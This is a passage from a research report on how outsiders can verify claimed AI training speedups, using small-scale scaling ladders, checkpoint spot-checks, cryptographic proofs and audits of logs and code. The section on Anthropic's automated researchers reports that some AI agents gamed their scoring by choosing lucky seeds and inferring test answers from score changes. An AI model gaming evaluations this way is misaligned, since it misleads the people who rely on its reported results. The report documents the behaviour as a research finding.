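Small models also need more careful tuning than large ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen settings per size, the losses followed no visible curve. With 64, the curve was clear but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of landing in that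 range at least once, a checker would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. Finding the real optimum takes longer, and 0.1 bits per character is already several times the loss difference that corresponds to a 1.25x speedup.

A ladder can therefore take more compute than the run it replaces. To compare pre-norm and post-norm, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,535 models with up to 134 million parameters. By their figures, 64 runs at 134 million parameters take as much compute as one run at a billion, so the study took about as much as 4.6 runs at a billion. Comparing the designs directly at that size would have taken two runs, though without tuning. A model with 10 billion parameters takes about 100 times as much compute to train as one with a billion, so the same study would use only 2.3% of the compute needed for two runs at 10 billion.

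### Matching the small runs to the large one

A small test is more reliable when it differs from the target only in size. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay with width, and following them removes one source of error. The learning rate should also fall to its final value in every run, which Lourie and colleagues found reduced the squared error of their predictions by 98%.

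The amount of text per weight needs to match because the best optimizer can change with the length of training. Batch size is harder to match, since developers usually train large models with much bigger batches than small ones. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares optimizers at several batch sizes with a fixed amount of text. It measures each optimizer by how much compute a well-tuned Muon would have needed to reach the same loss. By this measure, KL-SOAP-W had a speedup over AdamW of about 1.65 at the reference batch size, 2.0 at a batch size of 512,000 and 2.4 at 1 million. A checker who ran the ladder with small batches would therefore underestimate the gain for a developer who uses large ones.

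The size of an improvement can also depend on the architecture and training data. Volkova and colleagues tested the same optimizers on two model families, each trained on its own dataset. Muon was 2.08 times as data-efficient as AdamW in one family and 1.41 times in the other, with an error of 0.08 on each figure. Because this difference is far larger than the measurement error, a checker should run the smaller-scale tests with the architecture and data that the claim concerns.

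### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

The evidence on whether optimizer speedups shrink with scale is mixed. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' tests, Muon's speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew. The loss table in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) shows a flatter trend. Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's by 0.057 at 124 million parameters, 0.042 at 350 million and 0.041 at 760 million. With the simple exponent of 0.05, these gaps correspond to speedups of 1.41, 1.32 and 1.34. The losses have errors of up to 0.012, so the table fits either a steady gain or a slowly shrinking one.

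A single setting can determine whether an optimizer's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) tests an optimizer called ADANA, which has a setting κ. With κ at 0.75, ADANA's advantage over AdamW shrank at larger scales, as Muon's did. With κ at 0.85, the advantage grew with scale and reached a speedup of 1.4, which means 29% less compute and is a 40% saving by the paper's definition.

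Researchers can sometimes find out why a gain fades in larger models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting from smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one of 1.5 billion. The paper traces this to layer normalization and attention. Layer normalization divides values by their typical size plus a small constant, which dominates when the values are tiny and hides the change. The smaller weights also made the model attend too much to the first token. Fixing both problems restored the gain. A checker who tested the original change on a ladder of model sizes would have been right to reject it for large models, but a modified version was still worth testing.

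Over a longer period, the largest gains seem to have come from changes that help more at greater scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's speedup was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. The fitted curves put it at about 77x for the compute developers used in 2017. The team also removed later improvements to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule from a modern Transformer. The scaling exponent hardly changed, which suggests that the combined benefit of these improvements is about the same at any scale.

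Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 and estimate a total speedup of 3,360 times over the LSTM. They attribute 88% of this, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to the Chinchilla rule, which replaced an earlier rule that was wrong partly because it relied on very small models. The estimate depends on extending the curves to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest models in the experiment. The team also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM could reduce the estimated speedup.

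Their experiments also show that testing changes one at a time can overstate their combined effect. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold speedup over the LSTM, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold speedup. If a claimed gain is the total of twenty small improvements, a checker should train a model with all of them together.

This history may be a poor guide to a typical new claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may have helped more at large scale because developers were scaling up compute and looked for methods that suited it. Researchers with a fixed budget might have found methods that help equally at small scale. The record also leaves out ideas that looked poor on small models and were never tested on larger ones, where some might have worked.

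### Choosing between datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small test correctly identifies the better dataset. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds for each. Every training run was planned to last 100 tokens per parameter. The experiments took about 820,000 H100-hours, or $2.5 million at $3 an hour. Validation loss is a poor guide when the training data changes, so the team compared average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

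With 25 datasets there are 300 possible pairs. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, leaving about 60 wrong, where guessing would get 50% right. A run at 150 million takes about 2% of the compute of one at 1 billion, so testing at the smaller scale gets most decisions right with little compute. The 80% is an average over pairs with small and large differences, so the accuracy for two nearly equal datasets is probably lower.

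Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. A fitted curve could in principle show that one dataset will overtake another, which a single-size ranking cannot, and the team often saw trends cross. The fits probably added enough error to cancel that advantage. A checker who only wants to know which of two methods is better may therefore do as well with one carefully run small comparison as with runs at several sizes, although estimating a speedup still requires several sizes.

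Some abilities are too weak in small models to compare. On two sets of programming problems, small models almost never produced correct answers, so their scores predicted little. When the team instead measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, the accuracy of the team's decisions rose to about 80%. The same change did not help on two sets of mathematics problems, where decisions remained close to chance.

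### Effects that a small test misses

Testing on a ladder can lead researchers to reject a good change if its benefit appears only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested, including a newer form of normalization, saved little compute but made training more stable. Stability matters a great deal in a $1 billion run, where a sudden jump in the loss could waste weeks of computation. Tests on a small model can't show this benefit if the model trains smoothly with or without the change. A change that saves compute in small models may also make a deep one unstable, and the fitted curve wouldn't show this.

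Training for much longer can also reverse the ranking of training methods. A checker can test for this by training a small model on as many tokens per parameter as the large one, but the large model will still take many more steps. If a change does harm that builds up with the number of steps, the small run will end too soon to reveal it.

Changes made after pretraining are even harder to extrapolate from small models. Developers often train a pretrained model further on examples or rewards, and the result depends on what the model can already do. For instance, a method in which the model judges its own answers needs a model that judges well. Post-training methods also have no smooth curve like the one relating pretraining loss to compute, so a checker has less reason to expect a trend in small models to continue in larger ones.

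### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a large improvement on small models that did not carry over to a production model. The problem was how to train a stronger model using labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weaker model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the stronger one was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

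Anthropic scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean the student scored 70%.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

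The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, which let them select methods that happened to suit the test. Some picked lucky seeds or worked out individual test answers from changes in their score. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected. It also applied the best method to two kinds of task the agents had not worked on. The PGR was 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 for mathematics but made programming results worse.

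Anthropic then tried an agent-designed method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gives the gain as 0.5 points. The two accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective, but the full report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the full report is right, the result doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done on Sonnet 4.

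The method relied on how strongly the student preferred one answer to another before training. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly, and they hadn't tried letting the model reason before it chose. The trial changed the model family, data and training software as well as the scale, so scale alone may not explain the failure. Anthropic tested only one method and says the result may reflect the limits of an early trial. Still, the method achieved a PGR of 0.78 on small models but no measurable gain in production.

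The agents may also have abandoned good ideas because they tested them on small models. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models, but the researchers think they might work on more capable ones. In a follow-up study that The Indian Express reported in August 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 improved a model's results on all ten benchmarks they worked on, training it for about 30 minutes at a time on a single H200. Such short runs let an agent test many methods, but each promising one would still need a test on a larger model.

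### Using the ladder as a filter

Suppose 100 teams each claim a training improvement, and 20 of the claims are true at the target scale. Suppose also that ladders give the correct result for 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues found for datasets. Then 16 true claims and 16 false ones would pass, while 4 true claims and 64 false ones would fail. Running all 100 ladders would take about as much compute as 1.4 pairs of full-scale runs, before tuning. Testing the 32 passing claims at full scale would bring the total to about 33 pairs, a third of the compute needed to test every claim directly.

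The ladder removes four-fifths of the false claims using little compute, but passing it raises a claim's chance of being true only from 20% to 50%. The 50% figure assumes that the ladder is right as often for new methods as it was for datasets. A claimant can also dismiss a negative result by saying that the gain appears only in large models, so the ladder can reject such a claim only if the claimant has said how large the gain should be on each rung.

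A larger test gives more information but costs more. One pair of runs at a tenth of the target compute costs 10% of a full pair, or about $230 million for the largest claim. When extrapolating from that scale, a 4% difference in the exponent would change the speedup at full scale by only about 10%, compared with 32% when extrapolating from 1/1000 of the target compute. The checker would still have to assume that the trend holds over the last tenfold increase in compute.

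## Re-executing randomly chosen parts of the original run

If the claimant has already trained at full scale, a checker can test that run directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. In a spot-check, the checker re-executes a few short stretches of the run and compares the results with the claimant's record. This takes a small share of the original compute, but it tests only whether the run took place as described.

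### From record to verdict

The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the claimant saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, including the optimizer's state, and records the settings and the order of the data. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
2. The claimant commits to this record by publishing a hash of it.
3. Only then does the checker draw some segments at random.
4. For each one, the checker loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and arrives at a new set of weights.
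5. The segment passes if these weights are close enough to the claimant's next checkpoint.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and there is no practical way to find a different file with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the claimant to the record without revealing it. If the claimant hashes the checkpoints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on (a Merkle tree), they can later reveal one checkpoint and prove that it belonged to the committed record. The checker can also confirm from hashes alone that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the published model.

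*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the original scheme, both to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it and to check work that a developer had sent to untrusted machines. The checker first tests whether the starting weights look random, because a record that begins from a partly trained model leaves out earlier work. On two image classifiers, this test detected that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps or fewer. The checker then re-executes the segments with the largest weight changes, whereas later schemes draw segments at random.

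*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea for governments that want to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Shavit rejects full re-execution partly because it would take as much compute as all the original runs together. Verification is harder in this setting than in the original one. Someone with a stolen model lacks the true training record and wants to avoid the expense of training, but a developer hiding a violation has the record and may be willing to spend more than the run cost. A laboratory defending a false claim about its own model would be in the developer's position. Shavit therefore suggests that developers commit to the settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the run will produce. He leaves a provably secure method to future work.

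### How many segments to draw

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 99% chance of detection, (1 − f)^k must be at most 0.01, so k must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − f). The minimum k is 44 segments if 10% of the run is false and about 460 if 1% is false.

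The formula allows a checker to draw the same segment twice. Avoiding repeats reduces the number of draws needed, which matters when the draws cover much of the run. The table is for a run of 1,000 equal segments, and its costs are for draws without repeats at $3 per chip-hour, as before.

| False share of the run | Draws by the formula | Draws without repeats | Cost for a 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP run | Cost for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run |
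|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 7 | $20 | $7 million |
| 10% | 44 | 43 | $124 | $45 million |
| 1% | 459 | 368 | $1,060 | $383 million |
| 0.1% (one segment) | 4,603 | 990 | $2,850 | $1.03 billion |

Detecting a largely invented run by spot-check takes little compute, but catching a single false segment takes almost as much as repeating the whole run. Re-executing 44 of 1,000 segments gives only a 4.4% chance of finding one particular segment.

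The number of draws hardly depends on the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed. If the claimant saves 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, 44 segments make up 0.44% of the run, and checking the large run costs about $4.6 million. Detecting a 1% false share would take about 450 draws, or 4.5% of the run instead of 37%. But the claimant has to store ten times as many checkpoints.

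### How close is close enough

Re-executing part of an honest run rarely gives identical weights, because different chips, and sometimes the same chip, add numbers in a different order. The checker therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to pass honest runs but tight enough to fail false ones.

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the differences build up. They trained a small image classifier, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same data order. They compared the gap between the two resulting models with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. After a single step, the gap was 0.1% of that distance. After the full 200 passes through the data, it was about 95%. Forcing the software to use a fixed order of operations reduced the final gap to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage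 point. It didn't help on a larger classifier.

Comparing final weights after a full replay would therefore reveal little about whether the record was honest. Restarting from each recorded checkpoint keeps errors from accumulating, so the comparison needs short segments even if there is enough compute to replay the whole run. For the small classifier, one checkpoint per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, kept the error well below that of a full replay. If the small language-model run used batches of 400,000 tokens, each of its 1,000 segments would be similar in length, at 480 steps. The checker would have to measure how far a language model drifts over that many steps.

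### The SciCheck experiments

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a spot-check on 2,700 honest and dishonest training runs. They used three kinds of network, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: one classified physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. For the dishonest runs, they reversed part of the gradient (which the optimizer uses to update each weight), corrupted some of the training data, or skipped part of the training and fabricated the missing record.

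In SciCheck, the trainer posts a full description of a run before starting it, and the checker trains a reference model from the same description. The checker uses a statistical test to compare the trainer's reported gradients with those of the reference run, and spot-checks the trainer's run by re-executing ten segments of 50 steps each. The tolerance is ten times the largest error the checker finds when repeating segments of the reference run.

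Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the checker rejected. A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that rejected every run in these tests would score 0.40.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Accepted when 10% was invented | Accepted when 30% was invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
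| Physics classifier | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 2% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 4% |
| Digit reconstruction | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 2% |

SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, since these changes affect every segment. It also rejected every run that was half invented. With ten draws, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs that are 10% invented will pass, and at most 3% of those that are 30% invented. The measured rates are close to these limits. The image classifier's 47% pass rate was mostly due to bad luck in the draws, but one run passed because its only suspicious segment was partly genuine. On a scale where 1 is the error of a segment the trainer never computed, that segment had an error of 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. Rounding differences pushed the tolerance as high as 0.84 on this network.

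The spot-check accounted for nearly all of the system's ability to detect invented runs. Used alone, it matched the full system on two networks and slightly outperformed it on the third. The statistical tests ranked an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Re-executing the ten segments took between 0.32 and 1.40 seconds, but the full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, because the reference run is a full training run. For the physics classifier at 300,000 parameters, retraining took 24.8 seconds, the spot-check 0.38 seconds and the whole verification 51.6 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck takes more time than retraining. They spread the time for each reference run over 60 submissions, but someone checking one new recipe would need a full reference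 run for that recipe alone.

For a $1 billion run, a reference run would defeat the purpose of re-executing only parts of the original. Since the statistical tests added little, the checker could drop them and set the tolerance by repeating a few segments several times on different machines. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this shortcut, and their largest model is about 2,400 times smaller than the small language model priced here. Forged records have passed some early schemes, and SciCheck has not yet been tested against forgeries of that kind.

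### Storage, secrecy and the size of the checking cluster

A checkpoint that can restart an AdamW run contains the weights and two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, that is 14.4 gigabytes for the model with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 terabytes for one with 2 trillion. A thousand checkpoints take 14.4 terabytes for the small run and 24,000 for the large one. If storage rents for $20 per terabyte per month, the monthly bill is about $290 for the small run, or 10% of its training cost, and $480,000 for the large run, or 0.05% of its training cost. The percentage is lower for the large run because training compute grows faster than checkpoint size.

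Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage further by having the trainer commit to the run one pass through the data at a time. After each pass, the trainer publishes a hash, learns which segments the checker has drawn from that pass, and deletes the rest. This cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The detection formula then holds only if the trainer can learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones, so the team suggests selecting each segment independently with the same probability.

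Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the checker needs the weights, the training text and the code. Jia and colleagues let the trainer publish only hashes of the data and later reveal the batches drawn for checking. For a language model that reads its text once, checking 44 of 1,000 segments would expose 4.4% of the text. But a checkpoint from late in the run is almost the finished model, and few laboratories would give one to an outsider. Shavit proposes running the check on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The developer would load the secret material there, and the checker would learn only the result.

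Such a cluster would have to be large. One segment of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run takes about 347,000 chip-hours, or two weeks on 1,000 H100s. Checking 44 segments would take 10,000 H100s 64 days. If the cluster split the model among its chips differently than the original run did, the order of additions would change, so the checker would probably need a wider tolerance.

Shavit also counts the time a developer loses pausing to save checkpoints. He expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Re-executing 44 segments out of 1,000 adds an overhead of 4.4%, not counting storage and pauses.

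### Comparing two executions, and proving one

If two parties run the same training program and get different results, a referee can find out which is wrong without repeating the run. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), both parties publish hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ, and the parties re-run that interval with finer checkpoints until they reach a single training step. The referee then recomputes only the first operation in that step on which they disagree. The correct result wins as long as one party is honest. Honest parties must get exactly the same numbers for this to work, so Verde uses software that does additions in the same order on different chips. This software made training a 1-billion-parameter model 67% slower on an A100 and 374% slower on an older T4. Two runs with it on A100s would take about 3.3 times as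 long as one ordinary run. It works only on a single chip per party and at 32-bit precision, so it can't yet handle the largest runs. Verde helps a client who cannot train at all, but someone still has to pay for a complete second run.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to re-execute any of the run. The trainer would produce a short certificate that every step followed the declared procedure, and anyone could check it without seeing the weights or data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), checking the certificate for a whole run takes about 0.2 seconds, but producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite two to four minutes per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Both figures are for a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most weights unchanged.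 Arun and colleagues put the general overhead of proving at 10,000 times or more. Even at 1,000 times, proving the small run would cost $2.9 million, and proving the large one about $1 trillion. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the length and randomness of training and to each step's dependence on the last.

Proving the result of training takes far less computation than proving the training itself. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. Proving the main operations on a 512-token passage took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Measuring a 1% difference in loss would take much more text. A laboratory could use the proof to establish its model's loss without releasing the weights, but the proof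 doesn't show how much compute the laboratory used to train the model.

### A genuine run can still support a false claim

If every randomly chosen segment matches the original run, the checker has good evidence that most of the run happened as recorded. The claimed gain may still not be real, because the checker re-executes the claimant's settings and code. For example, an accurately recorded comparison against AdamW at the GPT-3 learning rate would pass, and so would one affected by Sophia's incomplete shuffling.

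A claimant can hide failed seeds in the same way. If a claimant trains the new method with ten seeds and reports only the best run, the record of that run is genuine, and re-executing it reproduces the same lucky result. SciCheck does not address this, because it deliberately lets the trainer explore in private and post only the runs they want verified.

The first addition needed is a record of both training runs being compared. For a claimed speedup of 1.25, re-executing 44 of 1,000 segments from each run takes 4.4% of 2.25C, or about a tenth of the compute of the claimant's run. This costs about $290 for the small claim and $103 million for the large one, compared with $6,500 and $2.3 billion for training both methods again.

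The second is to register every run in advance. The claimant would publish each run's settings, data order, planned length and purpose, so that abandoned runs remain visible. A public random number, drawn after registration, could fix the seed. The claimant could then no longer use secret trials to pick a lucky seed, and registering the same recipe ten times would be obvious.

Registration still depends on the claimant declaring every run. To detect undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold in memory, which inspectors would match to declared runs. He estimates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 60 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end, and 24,300 a year for a run the size of GPT-3. The small run here used about 1/220 of GPT-3's compute, so inspections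 could not realistically reveal a discarded seed at that scale.

With complete registration, spot-checks become most useful for long searches. The baseline search and final comparison described earlier involve 35 runs and take 43.5C to repeat. If one of the 35 were entirely invented, a random sample of 159 segments from all the runs would have a 99% chance of including part of it. Re-executing those segments takes at most 0.2C. For the small claim, that is about $570, compared with $125,000 for repeating all 35 runs. The checker could then rely on the claimant's record of which settings they had tried and what loss each had reached.

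But the record doesn't show how well untried settings would have worked. If the best learning rate in the search was the highest one tested, the checker has to train the baseline at a higher rate to see whether it improves. One such run costs $3,600 for the small claim and $1.3 billion for the large one, and its result could overturn the claimed speedup even if every re-executed segment matched the original runs.

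## Checking logs, checkpoints and reported data without retraining

A checker can learn a good deal from a training run's loss curves, configurations, code and saved weights with little or no further training. The table shows how much compute each check takes for the two runs described earlier, excluding the checker's labour. Checking a comparison of two methods takes about twice as much compute because it requires the artifacts from both.

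| Artifact | Check | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP run | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves and configurations | Compare them with the claim | None | None | Unequal data, run lengths or schedules |
| Code | Read it and test parts of it | Almost none | Almost none | Faulty data handling, steps missing from the paper |
| Final weights | Measure the loss on 10 million tokens | $0.05 (0.002% of the run) | $85 (0.00001%) | Misreported losses, leaked test text |
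| Late checkpoint | Repeat the last 10% of training | $290 (10%) | $104 million (10%) | A poor end to the learning-rate schedule |
| Full list of runs | Compare it with the paper | None | None | Omitted failures, unequal tuning |

### Loss curves and configurations

A configuration file lists a run's settings, and a loss curve records its loss during training. With both, the checker can work out how much text and compute the run used. The small run, for example, reads 192 billion tokens if it takes 480,000 steps of 400,000 tokens each. Suppose a claimant reports a speedup of 1.25 over a baseline that took 600,000 steps of the same size. If the new method's log also shows 600,000 steps, both methods used the same amount of text and there was no speedup.

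A reader can also check the running time. Even at peak speed, H100s would need 384 chip-hours for the small run. If the log shows 200, either the run was smaller than stated or the hardware was different.

The checker should also compare the two learning-rate schedules. If the baseline's curve stops while its learning rate is still high, its final loss is higher than it needed to be. Other settings can also suggest a weak baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues criticised AdamW baselines whose learning rate came from GPT-3, a different and much larger model. A checker could have found this by reading the configurations, but would have needed new training runs to measure how much a better rate would help.

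All of this assumes that the log is genuine. A short program can generate a convincing loss curve, so a log without hashed checkpoints to support it is weak evidence if the claimant might be dishonest.

### What reading the code can reveal

The code specifies what a run did in more detail than the paper does, and the two often differ. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes papers whose best scores depend on extra processing at test time that the published code leaves out. It also describes programs that train on the test data, which a reader could not detect from the paper alone. Such leakage is common. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a survey that found it in 648 papers that used machine learning for science.

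A careful reader could have caught the incomplete shuffling that distorted Sophia's baseline. Running the shuffling function on a list of numbered documents shows whether it mixes them thoroughly, and the test takes seconds and requires no training.

Confirming that the code runs is a much weaker check. The journal IEEE Access awards a "Code Reviewed" badge if a paper's code runs and produces the outputs its authors describe. López-Moreno and colleagues want verifiers to also compare specific claims with the results they get. Even when the results match, the baseline may have been weak. They cite an analysis of 18 algorithms from leading conferences in which only 7 were reproducible, and simple rules of thumb could outperform 6 of those.

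### Measuring the final weights again

Measuring a model's loss takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, a third of what training takes, and it needs far less text. On 10 million tokens, this takes about 1/58,000 of the compute of the small run and 1/12,000,000 of the large one. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 3 and vary independently, the average over 10 million tokens has an error of about 0.001, small enough to confirm a 1% difference in loss between two models. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error is somewhat larger, but testing both models on the same text cancels much of it.

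The checker should run this test on text written after both models were trained, since neither can have seen it. If part of the claimant's validation text leaked into the training data, the model's loss on that text will be misleadingly low. If the new method leads on the claimant's text but not on recent text, leakage is a likely cause.

The weights also show the model's size. If the new method's model has 10% more weights than the baseline's, some of the gain may come from the extra weights, and each training step will have taken about 10% more compute.

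### Continuing from a late checkpoint

With intermediate checkpoints, the checker can test the loss curve at several points. Measuring 20 checkpoints costs about $1 in compute for the small run and $1,700 for the large one. A claimant who wanted to fake a curve that passes this test would need 20 sets of weights with the right losses, which is much harder than making up 20 loss values.

A checkpoint that can restart training also lets the checker change how the run ends. Suppose the new method's learning rate fell to zero while the baseline's stopped at a tenth of its peak. The checker can load the baseline's checkpoint from 90% of the way through, lower the learning rate to zero over the remaining steps, and measure the final loss. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a speedup of 1.25 corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.036. If the new ending lowered the baseline's loss by 0.01, more than a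 quarter of that difference would have come from the learning rate schedule.

This test takes a tenth of the run's compute, so almost no one can do it for the largest models. It also can't undo earlier training mistakes. If the baseline used a poor learning rate or badly shuffled text from the beginning, the checkpoint already reflects that.

### A list that includes the failures

The artifacts of a single run contain no information about the runs the team discarded, and the best of many runs tends to look better than it is. A full list of runs, with their settings and final losses, shows how many candidates the team tried and how evenly it tuned the new method and the baseline. If the list contains 200 runs of the new method and 3 of the baseline, the checker should first tune the baseline.

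A team can leave runs off its list, but its spending is a rough test of whether the list is complete. The baseline search and final comparison described earlier cost about $125,000 for the small claim. If the team's bill for chips came to $200,000, the remaining $75,000 would have paid for about 20 more baseline runs. The team may have spent that money on something else, but it should be able to explain what.

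Publishing runs as they happen makes it harder to leave any out later. Marin, an open project led from Stanford University, does this. A researcher first describes a planned experiment in a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and then submits the code for others to review. When the run starts, anyone can watch its loss curve online. Because the plan is public before anyone knows the result, outsiders would notice if a failed run were missing from the final write-up. They still have to trust that nobody tried the idea privately first. Competing companies have a reason not to publish this way, because rivals could copy a successful method before the run had finished.

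Open records also need a host that will last. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and reported results, joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to stay free and neutral. It disappeared in mid-2025. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, some of its contents cannot be fully recovered, including old results tables and links to independent implementations.

### An error found in the Chinchilla paper

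In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found an error in one of the field's most influential results without training any models. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 language models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. They used three methods, and the third fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the other four numbers determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

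The original paper gave its results in a scatter plot but did not include the underlying numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, extracted them from the figure's file. Each point's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 models, excluded 5 outliers trained on very little text, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

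| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original formula fitted the recovered data badly. Its predictions were off in the same direction by an average of 0.05, but reading colours from the figure could explain an error of at most 0.015. The new fit was closer for 90% of the models.

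The original paper also claimed far too much precision. Under the formula above, the best model size grows as C^a, where C is the compute budget and a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which is 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 4,000 random resamples of their data and got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing the interval 50-fold would take 50², or 2,500, times as many models. Their data covered 240 models, so this would require 2,500 × 240 = 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team probably did fewer than 500.

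The third problem was that the original paper's formula implied a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla. The new fit also gives about 20.

The re-analysis did not overturn the paper's best-known advice to increase model size and training text at about the same rate, which other groups had also found. It did change the formula and its claimed precision. By the new fit, a team with Chinchilla's compute that followed the advice to use 70 tokens per parameter would end with a loss about 0.004 higher than with 20, and would need about 17% more compute to make up the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that had relied on the faulty formula, including some of Epoch AI's own. One had used it to decide how much longer to train a small model to save compute when the model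 is in use. The new fit is also uncertain, and for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

At the rates used here, the compute for the original experiments would cost about $219,000. The re-analysis needed only curve fitting, which anyone can repeat in a browser-based notebook. Curve fitting was enough because the error was in the analysis of the losses. If Hoffmann and colleagues had measured the losses wrongly or trained some models badly, the figure would have contained the same mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that an error in the plot could explain the mismatch, but members of the original team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

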